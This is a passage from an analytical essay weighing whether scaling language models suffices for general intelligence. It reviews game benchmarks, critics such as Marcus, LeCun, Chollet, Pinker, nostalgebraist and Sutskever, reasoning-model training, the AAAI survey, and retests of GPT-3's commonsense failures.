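Language models start with some knowledge of NetHack because people have written a great deal about it. Even so, *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports that GPT-5 averaged only 233 points when it had to pick single keystrokes. When it could call skills written as code, it averaged 1,279 points, and each game cost about $6 instead of $50.

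More recent models have done better with programming tools. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) let six models play ten games at a time. After each set, a model could revise its notes and write or improve programs for later games, while its weights stayed the same.

| Player | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAscend (2021) | All character types, hand-written rules | Median 5,300 |
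| GPT-5 | Single keystrokes | Mean 233 |
| GPT-5 | Coded skills | Mean 1,279 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, first 3 sets | Valkyries, expert guide, own programs | Mean 2,019 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, last 5 of 41 sets | Same | Mean 5,831 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, last 5 of 41 sets | Same | Mean about 420 |

The figures for Opus 5.5 and AutoAscend aren't comparable, although Opus 5.5 seems to have caught up. Opus 5.5 always played a Valkyrie, one of the easiest characters, and one in twenty of AutoAscend's Valkyries scored above 30,000. A few lucky games also raise a mean much more than a median. In one set of ten games, the best three accounted for 69% of Opus 5.5's points. The other five models scored between about 120 and 1,900.

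A second measure, progression, estimates how likely a human player who got that far would be to win. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PRO-LONG* that the best published game, by GPT-6 Astra, reached 20.61%. They gave the older GPT-5.6 a complete record of its play that it could search with code, and it reached 25.7% in its best first game and 40.8% in its best result over five linked games. These are the best of many runs, and the linked games all began from the same random seed, so some of the later gains may come from already knowing the dungeon. On average, the best of five games reached 24.5% with the record and 13.5% without it.

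Five years after the competition, general-purpose models can play a respectable opening, but none of these results is a win. Marcus was right that NetHack would be hard for networks. The best results come from language models that write programs, so he and his opponents can both cite them as support for their views.

### LeCun, Chollet and Pinker

Three other well-known critics agree with Marcus that scaling up text prediction will not be enough, but they give different reasons and would build different things. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, ridiculed Marcus's 2022 essay, replying that "cars with AI-powered driving assistance aren't hitting walls, or anything else either". He also disagrees with Marcus about symbols, and in a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio he called for replacing symbol manipulation outright.

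LeCun argues that text records too little about the world. A child learns that unsupported objects fall by watching and handling them, long before reading about it, and much of this knowledge is never written down. He wants networks that learn from video and predict what will happen next in abstract terms, rather than predicting every pixel or word. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that works on such models.

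He has also argued that producing text one token at a time makes errors pile up. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

If each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing an irretrievable error, the chance that the whole answer is correct is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.7% for 5,000. This calculation assumes that a model can't recover from its mistakes. That is false for reasoning models, which often notice a mistake and go back, and which solve hard mathematical problems in answers far longer than 5,000 tokens. His point about thin data is stronger. The Othello network shows that a model can learn the board from lists of moves, but a list of moves fully describes a game of Othello, whereas no text fully describes a kitchen.

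François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras and the ARC puzzles, objects to how people measure progress. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. On this view, a larger model gains skills without becoming more intelligent. Developers can give it those skills through training data, so it may perform well on thousands of tasks and still be slow to learn the next one.

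Singh and colleagues measured something close to Chollet's idea of learning efficiency, and found that the most skilled model was not the most efficient learner. Claude Fable 5 reached the highest level across the board games chess, Go and Hex, but GPT-5.6 Sol improved about five times as much for each dollar spent on learning. However, these models learned by writing notes and programs, and the prices that companies charge affect the result. GPT-3's advantage over GPT-2 in learning from a few examples also suggests that size improves efficiency. Chollet's puzzles have become much less of an obstacle too. GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% or 99.9% on the latest set, depending on the software around it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

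Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, separates the question of whether the human mind works like GPT-3 from the question of whether scaling up is a good way to build useful machines. A machine can be useful without working like a mind, just as an aeroplane can fly without being a good model of a bird. Pinker is confident that the human mind does not work like GPT-3. By his estimate, GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak well after about three years. People use language mainly to express their intentions and recognize those of others, whereas GPT-3 continues a text and has no way to take in or express an intention.

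On the second question, Pinker thinks that "general intelligence" has no clear meaning. He defines intelligence as using information to reach a goal in some environment, so he thinks there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. For example, a clever basketball tactic would be stupid if the player wanted to lose. He expects "better and better gadgets" rather than an all-purpose algorithm.

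Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, debated this with him in 2022. Aaronson answered with a thought experiment in which a simulation of Einstein's brain runs thousands of times faster than the original. He argued that, whatever the right definition of intelligence, it would be odd to call the simulation just another gadget. The example shows that "much more capable than any person at a wide range of intellectual work" is a meaningful idea, which is enough for most of the argument about scaling. It doesn't show that predicting text leads to that level of capability, and a faster Einstein would still have to wait for observations from other people's telescopes.

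Pinker's remarks about intentions have held up less well as claims about engineering than as claims about psychology. In 2022 he observed that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or draft legal briefs except to show off. Developers have since trained models to follow instructions and complete tasks, and people now use them for email and legal briefs. Users supply the intention in their requests, whether or not anything inside the model resembles a human intention.

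### When a network writes its own rules

In 2022 a hybrid usually meant a system that people had designed in two parts. AlphaGo, one of Marcus's examples, combined neural networks with a hand-written search through possible moves. Today a language model can write the symbolic part itself. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol play chess against a weakened version of the program Stockfish. At first it chose its own moves and scored almost nothing. It then wrote a chess engine, a program that looks ahead through possible moves, and scored 36.9% by letting the engine play. Similarly, Fox and colleagues found that letting GPT-5.5 run Python code raised its score on the ARC puzzle games from 27.2% to 38.3%.

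Marcus can fairly cite this evidence for his view. The improvement came from explicit operations over variables, run on an ordinary computer, without extra pretraining. But GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the chess engine itself, and it could do so because its developer had trained a large network on human text and code. A weaker network gets much less from the same tools. GPT-5.6 Luna had the same opportunities to learn in all three board games and showed no reliable improvement.

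So Marcus seems right that dependable calculation comes from running a symbolic program rather than from a network's weights alone, though the scalers seem right that people don't have to write that program by hand. Marcus also counts DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 as a victory for hybrids, because its training used fixed rules to check some of its answers. But those rules were used only during training, and the model that people use is still a neural network.

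Access to rules doesn't remove brittleness either, because the rules themselves can be brittle. In one NetHack game, the screen showed an open door as a dash, the same character as a wall, so the route-finding program that GPT-5.6 Sol had written treated the door as impassable. The model kicked the door, decided that the level was sealed, and finished with 119 points. Claude Opus 5.5's program got stuck in the same place, but the neural network was flexible enough to work around the program's rule. The model noticed the problem, used a different command to walk past the door, and went on to score 15,718.

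A model can also write a good rule and fail to apply it. GPT-5.5 learned from its chess games that capturing a certain pawn early with a knight was a mistake, and it kept adding notes and checks against the move. But the move came from its list of prepared openings, which it used before any of the checks could run, so it went on making the capture and losing games.

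## The view that scale is necessary but not sufficient

Many researchers hold a position between that of Branwen, who expects networks to stop making odd mistakes as they grow, and that of Marcus, who expects the mistakes to stay. They think a general intelligence will probably need very large networks, but also something that enlarging today's networks won't supply. Unlike Marcus, several of them look for the missing part in new training methods rather than in symbols.

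One experiment shows why size might be necessary even for learning a simple rule. Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon trained networks on Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid turns on or off depending on its neighbours. Their smallest network had enough parameters to represent the rules exactly, but, as *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* recounts, it did not learn to predict even two steps ahead from more than a million examples. Networks with several times the necessary parameters did better, but the number of extra parameters they needed grew quickly with the number of steps. Springer and Kenyon suggest that training succeeds only if some of the random starting values are close to a solution, which is more likely in a larger network. If so, extra parameters help a network find a rule, but adding them soon becomes an inefficient way to do it.

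### The step nostalgebraist rejects

The blogger nostalgebraist gave an early version of the intermediate view in *larger language models may disappoint you*. He wrote it in July 2021 and published it that November as an unfinished draft that he no longer fully endorsed. In it, he accepted most of Branwen's pretraining argument. He agreed that the loss may keep falling as developers add compute and data, and that a model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.

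He also rejects a claim the enthusiasts depend on, that each affordable increase in scale makes models noticeably smarter. A language model might eventually become a general intelligence, but it matters whether a noticeable gain takes 10 times the scale or 10¹⁰⁰ times. The abilities people care about could also depend on the last reductions in loss, which are too small to tell from noise. Branwen himself agrees that good sense barely affects the loss, which makes this worry hard to dismiss.

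### Fewer failures, equally absurd

According to nostalgebraist, scale mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already have, making them more dependable and easier to bring out, but adds no fundamentally new ones. He argues partly from the loss formula. Raising the probability of a correct token from 1% to 2% lowers the loss on that token by 0.69, while raising it from 50% to 51% lowers it by only 0.02. Training therefore favours improvement where a model is worst, so even a small model becomes passable at most things, and a larger one gets somewhat better at all of them.

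He tested a claim of this kind about American presidents. OpenAI's researchers had reported that models with about 100 million parameters identified every president as George Washington, and that models needed about 3 billion to understand the order. He gave a list of presidents with their dates to several sizes of GPT-2, all with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and looked at the probabilities for each next name. The smaller models often ranked the right name among their ten most likely guesses, even when it wasn't first, which showed that they contained some of the knowledge, but too weakly for an ordinary question to reveal it.

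His second comparison is weaker. On most tasks in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model one five-hundredth its size, with further training on the task. That could mean that size added little, or that prompting failed to bring out much of what GPT-3 could do. He wrote that nobody knew which, then corrected himself in November because another team had found a better way to extract knowledge from GPT models.

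His most important claim about brittleness is that the remaining failures don't become more reasonable. In one GPT-3 sample, a plot summary of a Harry Potter film has Dumbledore killed and later sitting in the hospital wing, then abruptly becomes a cheerful review of the film. He says larger models "fall just as hard", though they write for longer before something like this happens.

He compares this with a mathematics test. A student who scores 50% has usually learned half the material. A language model with the same score may be able to solve every problem but fail half of them, either at random or because the question said "solve for X" instead of "find X". This is like model B in the first section, whose mistakes could turn up anywhere. If he is right, scale raises model B's score without giving it model A's predictable pattern of errors. His evidence is one person's impression from reading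 tens of thousands of samples, many from a bot he ran on models with up to 6.1 billion parameters.

The strongest reply came from a commenter called janus, who pointed out that greater reliability can amount to a new ability. An example would be a task that takes 100 tokens and fails if any token is wrong.

| Chance that each token is acceptable | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
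| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

LeCun used this formula to argue that long answers must fail, but here it shows how a steady fall in errors can make an impossible task routine. Nostalgebraist answered that the argument doesn't fit ordinary writing, where an odd word seldom ruins the whole text. He conceded that it might explain why GPT-3 seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly. The argument has more force now that people give models tasks with hundreds of steps.

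### How his predictions fared

There was already evidence against nostalgebraist's claim that abilities grow gradually when he published it. In a note added that November, he reported early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which performance on two tasks jumped at around 100 billion parameters. He still thought most such jumps appear because people treat an ability as something a model either has or lacks.

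He also predicted that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not, and that their abstract reasoning would amount to little. This forecast was wrong for language models, which are now strong at mathematics, as the Olympiad gold medals show. However, developers used reinforcement learning as well as size to achieve this, so we can't tell from the result whether enlarging GPT-3 would have been enough.

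Other predictions of his were more accurate. He expected larger models to have a great effect and take over routine work with language, and much of that has happened. He also wrote that GPT-4 would still contradict itself by bringing Dumbledore back from the dead, only less often. A leading model would now rarely make such a crude contradiction within a page, but his broader prediction, that models would keep making absurd mistakes despite their impressive skills, held for years after GPT-4.

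In a comment under the post, he described his reasoning as a game between a "babbler", which produces arguments that sound like him, and a "critic", which can discard a whole argument. GPT-3 had no critic, so once it had written a bad sentence, it treated that sentence as part of the text to continue. He doubted that language models would develop a critic internally and thought it would work better to put one inside a larger system. He was right that a critic was missing, but apparently wrong to doubt that a network could develop one, since reasoning models now drop bad lines of thought within a single stream of text that one network writes.

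### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever's change of emphasis attracted more attention because The Obsolete Newsletter and others regarded him as perhaps the most influential believer in scaling. In November 2024 he told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and in a talk that December he described pretraining as a phase that would end. The newsletter pointed out that this account favored his new company, Safe Superintelligence, which has much less money than its rivals.

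He explained his position at length a year later in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 podcast interview with Patel. He divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and now another age of research, "just with big computers". He said pretraining was a low-risk investment for companies because they knew that more data and compute would bring better results, but that the data is finite. He thinks 100 times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what models can do.

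Sutskever still agrees that building the very best system takes a great deal of compute, but he says that discovering a new method often doesn't. Researchers trained AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64.

His main complaint is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". They do well on hard tests and then fail in ways nobody would expect from their scores. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologizes and introduces a second bug. When the user points that out, it apologizes again and brings back the first.

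He offers two explanations. The more whimsical one is that reinforcement learning makes models too narrowly focused. The other is that developers have to choose which tasks to use for reinforcement learning, whereas in pretraining they used all the text they could get. Because they want good scores on release day, they choose tasks that resemble the tests. This would do little harm if models generalized well, but he thinks they don't.

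Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever says models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and generate more.

Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, which may be part of why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people have a better way of learning, one that machines could probably use too. He has ideas about what it is but declined to share them.

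This diagnosis comes from someone who has built such models, and he calls the gap "super obvious", but the interview contains no measurement of it. Patel also raised the possibility that developers could keep adding training tasks until these cover most of what users want. A student with 10,000 hours of practice in every subject would be hard to catch out. Whether that can work depends on how much of the world's work falls outside any list of tasks, which is Marcus's question about outliers.

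### How developers train reasoning models

Reasoning models begin as ordinary pretrained language models. Developers then put them through a second kind of training, which in its simplest form works like this:

1. Developers collect problems whose answers software can check, such as sums with known results or programs with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at a problem, including its intermediate steps, which can run to many thousands of tokens.
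3. A checker scores each attempt, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The training algorithm makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable, and moves on to the next problem.

A common version compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. If $a_j$ is attempt $j$, $r_j$ its score and $\bar r$ the average score, the parameters $\theta$ change in proportion to

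$$\sum_j (r_j-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(a_j)$$

The last factor is the direction in which to adjust the parameters to make the attempt more likely. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, so the average is 0.25. Each successful attempt then gets a weight of +0.75 and each failed one −0.25. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting what a person wrote, whereas here it gets credit for its own steps, including ones no person wrote down, as long as they lead to the right answer.

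If all 16 attempts fail, each gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has about a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 16. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes, which is a good argument that scale is necessary.

The method is also wasteful because it scores an attempt only at the end. Sutskever expects developers to make more use of value functions, which estimate during an attempt whether it is going well. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't have to finish the game to know that something went wrong. Sutskever thinks value functions would make learning faster but wouldn't achieve anything that couldn't be achieved without them.

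After training, developers can also use more computation on each answer by letting the model write for longer. Noam Brown of OpenAI told an audience in 2024 that letting a poker program run for 20 seconds on a hand helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer, The Obsolete Newsletter reported. Poker is an unusually favourable case. With o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, each roughly equal gain in score took several times more computation per answer than the last.

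### Another axis, or a concession

On one reading, all this is still scaling, because developers have moved to a second quantity and results improve as they increase it. This also fits Sutton's lesson about search and learning. Sutskever himself describes a transition from one type of scaling to another. He also says that companies now spend more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, although he got this from Twitter posts, which *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) calls a vague and sketchy source.

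Reasoning models can also be read as evidence that pretraining was not enough. On this reading, training them is no longer pure scaling because the training objective changed, and larger pretrained models such as GPT-4.5 had improved less than developers hoped. Sutskever also leans toward this view. He says he "wouldn't even call it scaling" and would rather ask whether developers are using their compute most productively.

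Both readings are accurate, because they answer different questions. Reasoning models are evidence against the claim that enlarging GPT-3 would have been enough, but not against neural networks or spending more on computation. The Obsolete Newsletter drew the same distinction in 2024, when it argued that a plateau in pretraining does not mean deep learning has hit a wall.

How far the new skills spread matters more for brittleness. If practice on checkable problems also makes a model more reliable on tasks whose answers can't be checked, then more reinforcement learning could achieve what Branwen expected larger models to achieve. If the gains are limited to problems like those in training, as Sutskever's example of the first student suggests, developers will have to fix one weakness at a time.

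### What AI researchers told the AAAI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the best-known survey on this question (AAAI, 2025). In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence.

The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer, so the 76% may not be a share of all 475. For instance, just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. Few respondents worked at the companies that build the largest models. People at those companies know more about unreleased results, but they also have a financial interest in optimism.

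The question behind the 76% was about scaling up the approaches of the time, though people often cite the figure as a vote against neural networks. Sutskever and LeCun both think today's methods need more than scale, and both are building neural networks. Someone could also answer "unlikely" because they expect one more invention as important as the transformer. By early 2025 "current approaches" arguably included the first reasoning models, so it is unclear whether later advances in training them would count as scaling or as something new.

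Many respondents thought that reasoning, at least, would require more than neural networks. AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, and 61.8% of those who answered put it at half or more. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reported that the vast majority thought neural networks alone would not be enough for human-level intelligence. The question about scaling doesn't support that by itself. The answers about reasoning come closer, but they are hard to interpret because nobody has defined what it means for a system to be 50% symbolic. For example, a language model that writes and runs its own chess engine could count as almost entirely neural or as mostly symbolic.

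The panel's list of gaps includes long-term planning, causal reasoning, a structured memory of past events and continued learning, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Sutskever emphasizes continued learning. He points out that a person isn't a general intelligence in the sense of knowing how to do every job, and he imagines a system more like a brilliant 15-year-old, who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor by doing the work.

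## Whether GPT-3's failures count against scaling

Much of the early argument about scale was over particular mistakes GPT-3 made in August 2020. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, presented them as evidence that a much larger text predictor still didn't understand the world. Two years later, Scott Alexander retested some of them and argued that such mistakes disappear within one or two new models.

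### The August 2020 tests

GPT-3's best-known mistake came in response to a prompt in which someone pours a glass of cranberry juice, absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." When the prompt had bleach instead of grape juice, the drinker only ended up in hospital in GPT-3's most probable continuation.

Marcus and Davis (2020) published this answer with five other failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review. They thought GPT-3 was copying a pattern from stories, in which a person who can't smell a drink and swallows it often dies. When they asked a longer question that offered "safe" and "dangerous" as choices, GPT-3 correctly answered that the mixture was safe. An optimist might conclude that GPT-3 had contained the relevant fact about grape juice all along. Marcus and Davis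 replied that users can't tell in advance which wording will work. Both can be right, since a model can contain a fact and still fail to use it.

The six failures came from a larger set of tests, which Marcus and Davis published in full in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests for them. He used about 80 prompts, most of them twice, once with GPT-3 always outputting its most probable next token and once with some randomness. Of the 157 runs, Marcus and Davis rated 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

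These totals don't measure how often GPT-3 went wrong. Marcus and Davis wrote the prompts to be difficult and first tried them in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3. They discarded every prompt that the game handled reasonably, without recording how many. They call the totals "essentially meaningless" and strongly discourage anyone from using the prompts as a benchmark.

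Even with this selection, a few clear cases are enough to show that GPT-3 made elementary errors about drinks, furniture, clothes and people's intentions. But the article also made a broader claim, that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more". That claim is about the cause of the errors, and a list of errors is not enough to establish it.

The full record also shows how much GPT-3's answers varied between runs. In one published failure, a dining table is wider than a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half. In the other run it proposed taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis rated a success. In another published failure, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and GPT-3 switched to the history of a cremation association. In the other run, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which they also rated a success. The article showed only the failures,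 though it linked to the complete list.

### Retesting the failures

In his June 2022 post *My Bet*, Alexander tested OpenAI's latest model on two sets of prompts that earlier models had failed. The first set was nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, taken from a January 2020 essay by Marcus. The new model got five clearly right, or up to seven by Alexander's more generous count. It answered correctly that two trophies plus one more make three, and that someone who grew up in Mykonos speaks Greek.

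Alexander thought some of the remaining errors came from the wording of the prompts. In one prompt, the speaker says they grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, and the model had to fill in which language they speak fluently. It chose Spanish. Alexander points out that Americans rarely tell each other that they are fluent in English, so Spanish is a sensible guess about what the text would say. When he asked what a person from Trenton would most likely have as a first language, the model answered English. It answered another prompt, about keys left in a pub, correctly only on the third wording. He makes a good case that the model had learned the answers, but his need to reword the questions supports Marcus and Davis's complaint that nobody knows which wording will work.

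Alexander then gave the new model the six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in the Technology Review article, and scored it 4.5 out of 6. It passed the grape juice, table, lemonade and dry-cleaning prompts. It got half credit on a prompt about a lawyer who considers wearing a bathing suit to court, and no credit on one about buying a present.

Davis and Marcus objected that someone who retests only failures can find improvement but never deterioration. Such retests are also subject to regression to the mean, because a model that answers partly at random will get some of its failures right on a second try without having improved. The 2020 tests give a rough idea of how many. Every prompt in them had already failed in AI Dungeon, yet 45% of the runs on GPT-3 itself succeeded. If each of Alexander's six prompts had the same 45% chance, he would have seen four or more successes about a quarter of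 the time even with no improvement. Two of his four clear successes, the table and the lemonade, were prompts that the original GPT-3 had already passed in one of its two runs.

*Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reran the whole set on the model text-davinci-002 to look for deterioration as well.

| Rating | GPT-3 in 2020 (157 runs) | text-davinci-002 in 2022 (80 runs) |
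|---|---|---|
| Success | 71 (45%) | 40 (50%) |
| Flawed | 16 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| Failure | 70 (45%) | 32 (40%) |

Some answers had become worse. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly answered that six frogs on a log become seven when two leave and three join, but in 2022 the newer model gave five.

The success rate rose by 4.8 percentage points. If all the runs were independent, the standard error of that difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, would be

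$$\sqrt{\frac{0.452\times 0.548}{157}+\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{80}}\approx 0.069$$

or 6.9 points. The improvement is therefore only about 0.7 standard errors. The usual 95% range runs from a decline of 9 points to a gain of 18, so the totals are compatible with no change and also with a substantial improvement. The runs weren't really independent either, because most prompts appear twice in the 2020 total and some are near-copies of others. Comparing the two years prompt by prompt could be more precise, but the settings also differed.

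The success rate may also understate the progress. Davis and Marcus themselves noticed that the 2022 model gave fewer laughable answers, stayed on the subject and varied less between runs. But they graded strictly, so one bad detail could fail a long, mostly sensible answer. Asked about soup served without a spoon, for example, the model sensibly suggested asking the waiter for one, but it failed because it added that a fork might do. Under such strict grading, errors can become subtler while the failure rate barely changes. The drop in laughable answers is some evidence against nostalgebraist's claim that the remaining failures stay just as absurd, although the 2022 model differed from GPT-3 in ways that had little to do with scale.

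### What had changed between the models

Alexander described the 2022 model as bigger than GPT-3 and claimed in the full title of his post that size solves such mistakes. OpenAI never announced that the 2022 model was bigger. In the forum thread *What is the model size of text-davinci-001/002/003?*, a user guessed that it had 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3, because both models had "davinci" in their names. Zhou and colleagues list its successor, text-davinci-003, at 175 billion.

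We do know the training differed. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* quotes OpenAI as saying that it trained text-davinci-002 further on answers written by people and on model answers that human raters had given the top mark. Alexander didn't name the model he used, but it was almost certainly text-davinci-002, since the answer he got about the lawyer begins with nearly the same sentence as the one Davis and Marcus got.

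So neither rerun tested size. Both compared a raw text predictor with one that OpenAI had trained to give good answers, probably with the same number of parameters. The dry-cleaning prompt suggests how much such training can matter. In it, the speaker left some clothes at the dry cleaner's yesterday, has yet to pick them up, and asks where they are. GPT-2 failed, and GPT-3, with over 100 times as many parameters, replied, "I have a lot of clothes," which could be the next line of a story but is useless as an answer. The 2022 model answered that the clothes were at the dry cleaner's. A different kind of training apparently helped here where adding parameters hadn't, though one prompt can't show that training generally matters more than size.

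### From one size to every size

Marcus concluded from GPT-2's mistakes that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. He called the model a "monumental experiment" in John Locke's idea that the mind starts as a blank slate and learns everything from experience, and wrote that the experiment had failed so far.

In a second post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replied by comparing the models with the brain. He put GPT-2 at about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 at about 100 billion. He said the brain doesn't correspond neatly to a neural network, and that nobody would know how to begin calculating its parameter count even if it did, but he offered 100 trillion as the "irresponsible answer." By these figures, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a brain and reasoned poorly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned somewhat better. He couldn't see how anyone could infer from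 this that a brain-sized network would fail.

His caveat is important because 100 trillion is a common estimate of the number of connections between brain cells, and nobody knows how many parameters a connection is equivalent to. A brain also learns from different material and in a different way. But his reply only requires that networks could become much larger than GPT-3, and they could.

A network's failure at one size suggests that larger networks will fail too only if there is reason to think the cause would persist. Marcus had such a reason in his 1997 experiment, because the input for the last digit was always zero and enlarging the network could not have helped. The grape-juice failure is different because the relevant information was probably in GPT-3's training text. Marcus and Davis point out that the web has many recipes that mix cranberry and grape juice, and GPT-3 used this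 information when they changed the question. Their tests don't reveal any obstacle that would keep a larger network from using it more reliably.

### From steady gains to eventual success

The optimistic inference also has a gap. Alexander imagined an ideal test of every reasoning problem one might ask a person. He asked why some later GPT shouldn't reach 100% if GPT-2 scored 20% and GPT-3 scored 40%.

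Two scores are compatible with very different results from larger models. If every hundredfold increase in parameters added another 20 points, the scores would run 20, 40, 60, 80, 100. If each increase added half as much as the one before, they would run 20, 40, 50, 55 and never pass 60. Even with steady gains, a network the size of a brain would score only 70%, because a brain by Alexander's measure is 1,000 times larger than GPT-3, or one and a half hundredfold steps. He made up the percentages to illustrate his question, so this isn't a forecast. The answer depends on the shape of the curve, which nobody could determine from two models.

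Alexander mostly claimed less than this. He wrote that he didn't know whether a brain-sized GPT would reason as well as a brain, only that GPT's performance was poor evidence against it. He made the stronger claim in the earlier post, predicting from past experience that OpenAI would release "DALL-E-3" in a year or two and that it would solve all the problems he had found. He expected this image generator to be much larger than DALL-E 2 but otherwise basically the same. OpenAI later released a DALL-E 3, but it didn't solve all those problems.

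### Where larger models gained least

Comparing models that differ mainly in size is a better test of scaling than any list of prompts, and Marcus cited such comparisons in his 2022 Nautilus essay. DeepMind had trained six language models, the largest of which, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters. Size helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognizing toxic language, and less with logic and mathematics. Google had compared versions of LaMDA, a conversational model, with up to 137 billion parameters. Larger versions conversed better, but the gains were smaller for safety and for groundedness, the extent to which known sources support what the model says.

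Marcus took Google's result to mean that larger models become more fluent but no more trustworthy. This goes further than Google's report, which found that trustworthiness improved, but less than fluency did. The gap is still a problem for anyone who expects all abilities to improve together, because users notice fluency first and may trust a model more than its accuracy justifies.

Toxicity is a poor measure of whether scaling works. Gopher's larger versions were better at recognizing toxic text but more likely to respond to a toxic prompt with toxic text. Next-token training rewards this because people who write one insult often write another. Similarly, a model that imitates human writing more closely may repeat common misconceptions more often. Larger models did worse on one test of truthfulness, a pattern called inverse scaling. In both cases, the network improved at its training task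 while becoming less useful.

Logic and groundedness are harder to explain in this way. Slow progress in logic fits Branwen's view that networks learn to reason late, but it also fits Marcus's view that something is missing. Google significantly improved LaMDA's safety and groundedness by training it on examples that people had rated and letting it look things up in outside sources. These results are good evidence against pure scaling as an efficient way to make a model trustworthy. They give less support to Marcus's case for symbols, since Google mostly just trained the same neural network further, although the search tool does add something from outside the network.

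### Do new failures reveal a missing ability?

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, his reply to Alexander's first post, Marcus conceded that the newer models were more likely to get any given example right, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He argued that this was beside the point because what matters is whether the general kinds of failure recur, and he and Davis could still break the models easily. He inferred that the models had no "cognitive models of the world".

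Researchers had just found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's scores on some tests. In a new example, Davis added the phrase to a question about when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. GPT-3's response was that someone must bury the cow, that a new cow takes nine months to be born, and that the dead cow would therefore be alive again in nine months.

Alexander had described exchanges like this as a cycle. Someone releases a model, Marcus finds trivial tasks that it fails, a later model does them, and critics find slightly harder tasks. Alexander admitted that the cycle doesn't prove Marcus wrong, because programmers could have fixed each flaw in ELIZA, a very simple 1960s chatbot, without making it intelligent.

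How easily critics find new failures depends on how often the model fails and how hard they look. Suppose two people try 300 difficult prompts in a day. If the model fails 30% of them, they find about 90 failures. If it fails only 1%, they still find three on average, with a 95% chance of finding at least one. Since people usually publish the failures without the number of attempts, readers can't tell these models apart. Marcus partly acknowledged this when he wrote that GPT-4 might make fewer glaring errors per attempt, or take three paragraphs to break instead of one. Either change would be a measurable improvement, but it wouldn't count in Alexander's favour if the only question were whether failures exist.

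People fail such questions too. Alexander put the prompts to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. He pointed out that a five-year-old isn't missing a part of the brain that adults have, so a poor score can come from doing the right thing badly. He tested only one child on a few questions, and children learn to answer them as they grow up, whereas it is disputed whether larger language models will. Still, the comparison shows that we can't infer a missing ability from mistakes alone.

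Marcus's inference would be stronger if failures of one kind stayed equally common on new problems while models improved at everything else. A commenter under the 2023 post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* suggested that if some class of problems will stay hard, someone should be able to build a benchmark that models keep failing. Another commenter defended moving on to new failures, arguing that because nobody has an exact definition of human intelligence, pointing out important abilities that a model lacks is a fair way to argue that it isn't generally intelligent yet. That is right, but it is a weaker conclusion than that scaling can't produce general intelligence.

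### GPT-4 and the bet nobody made

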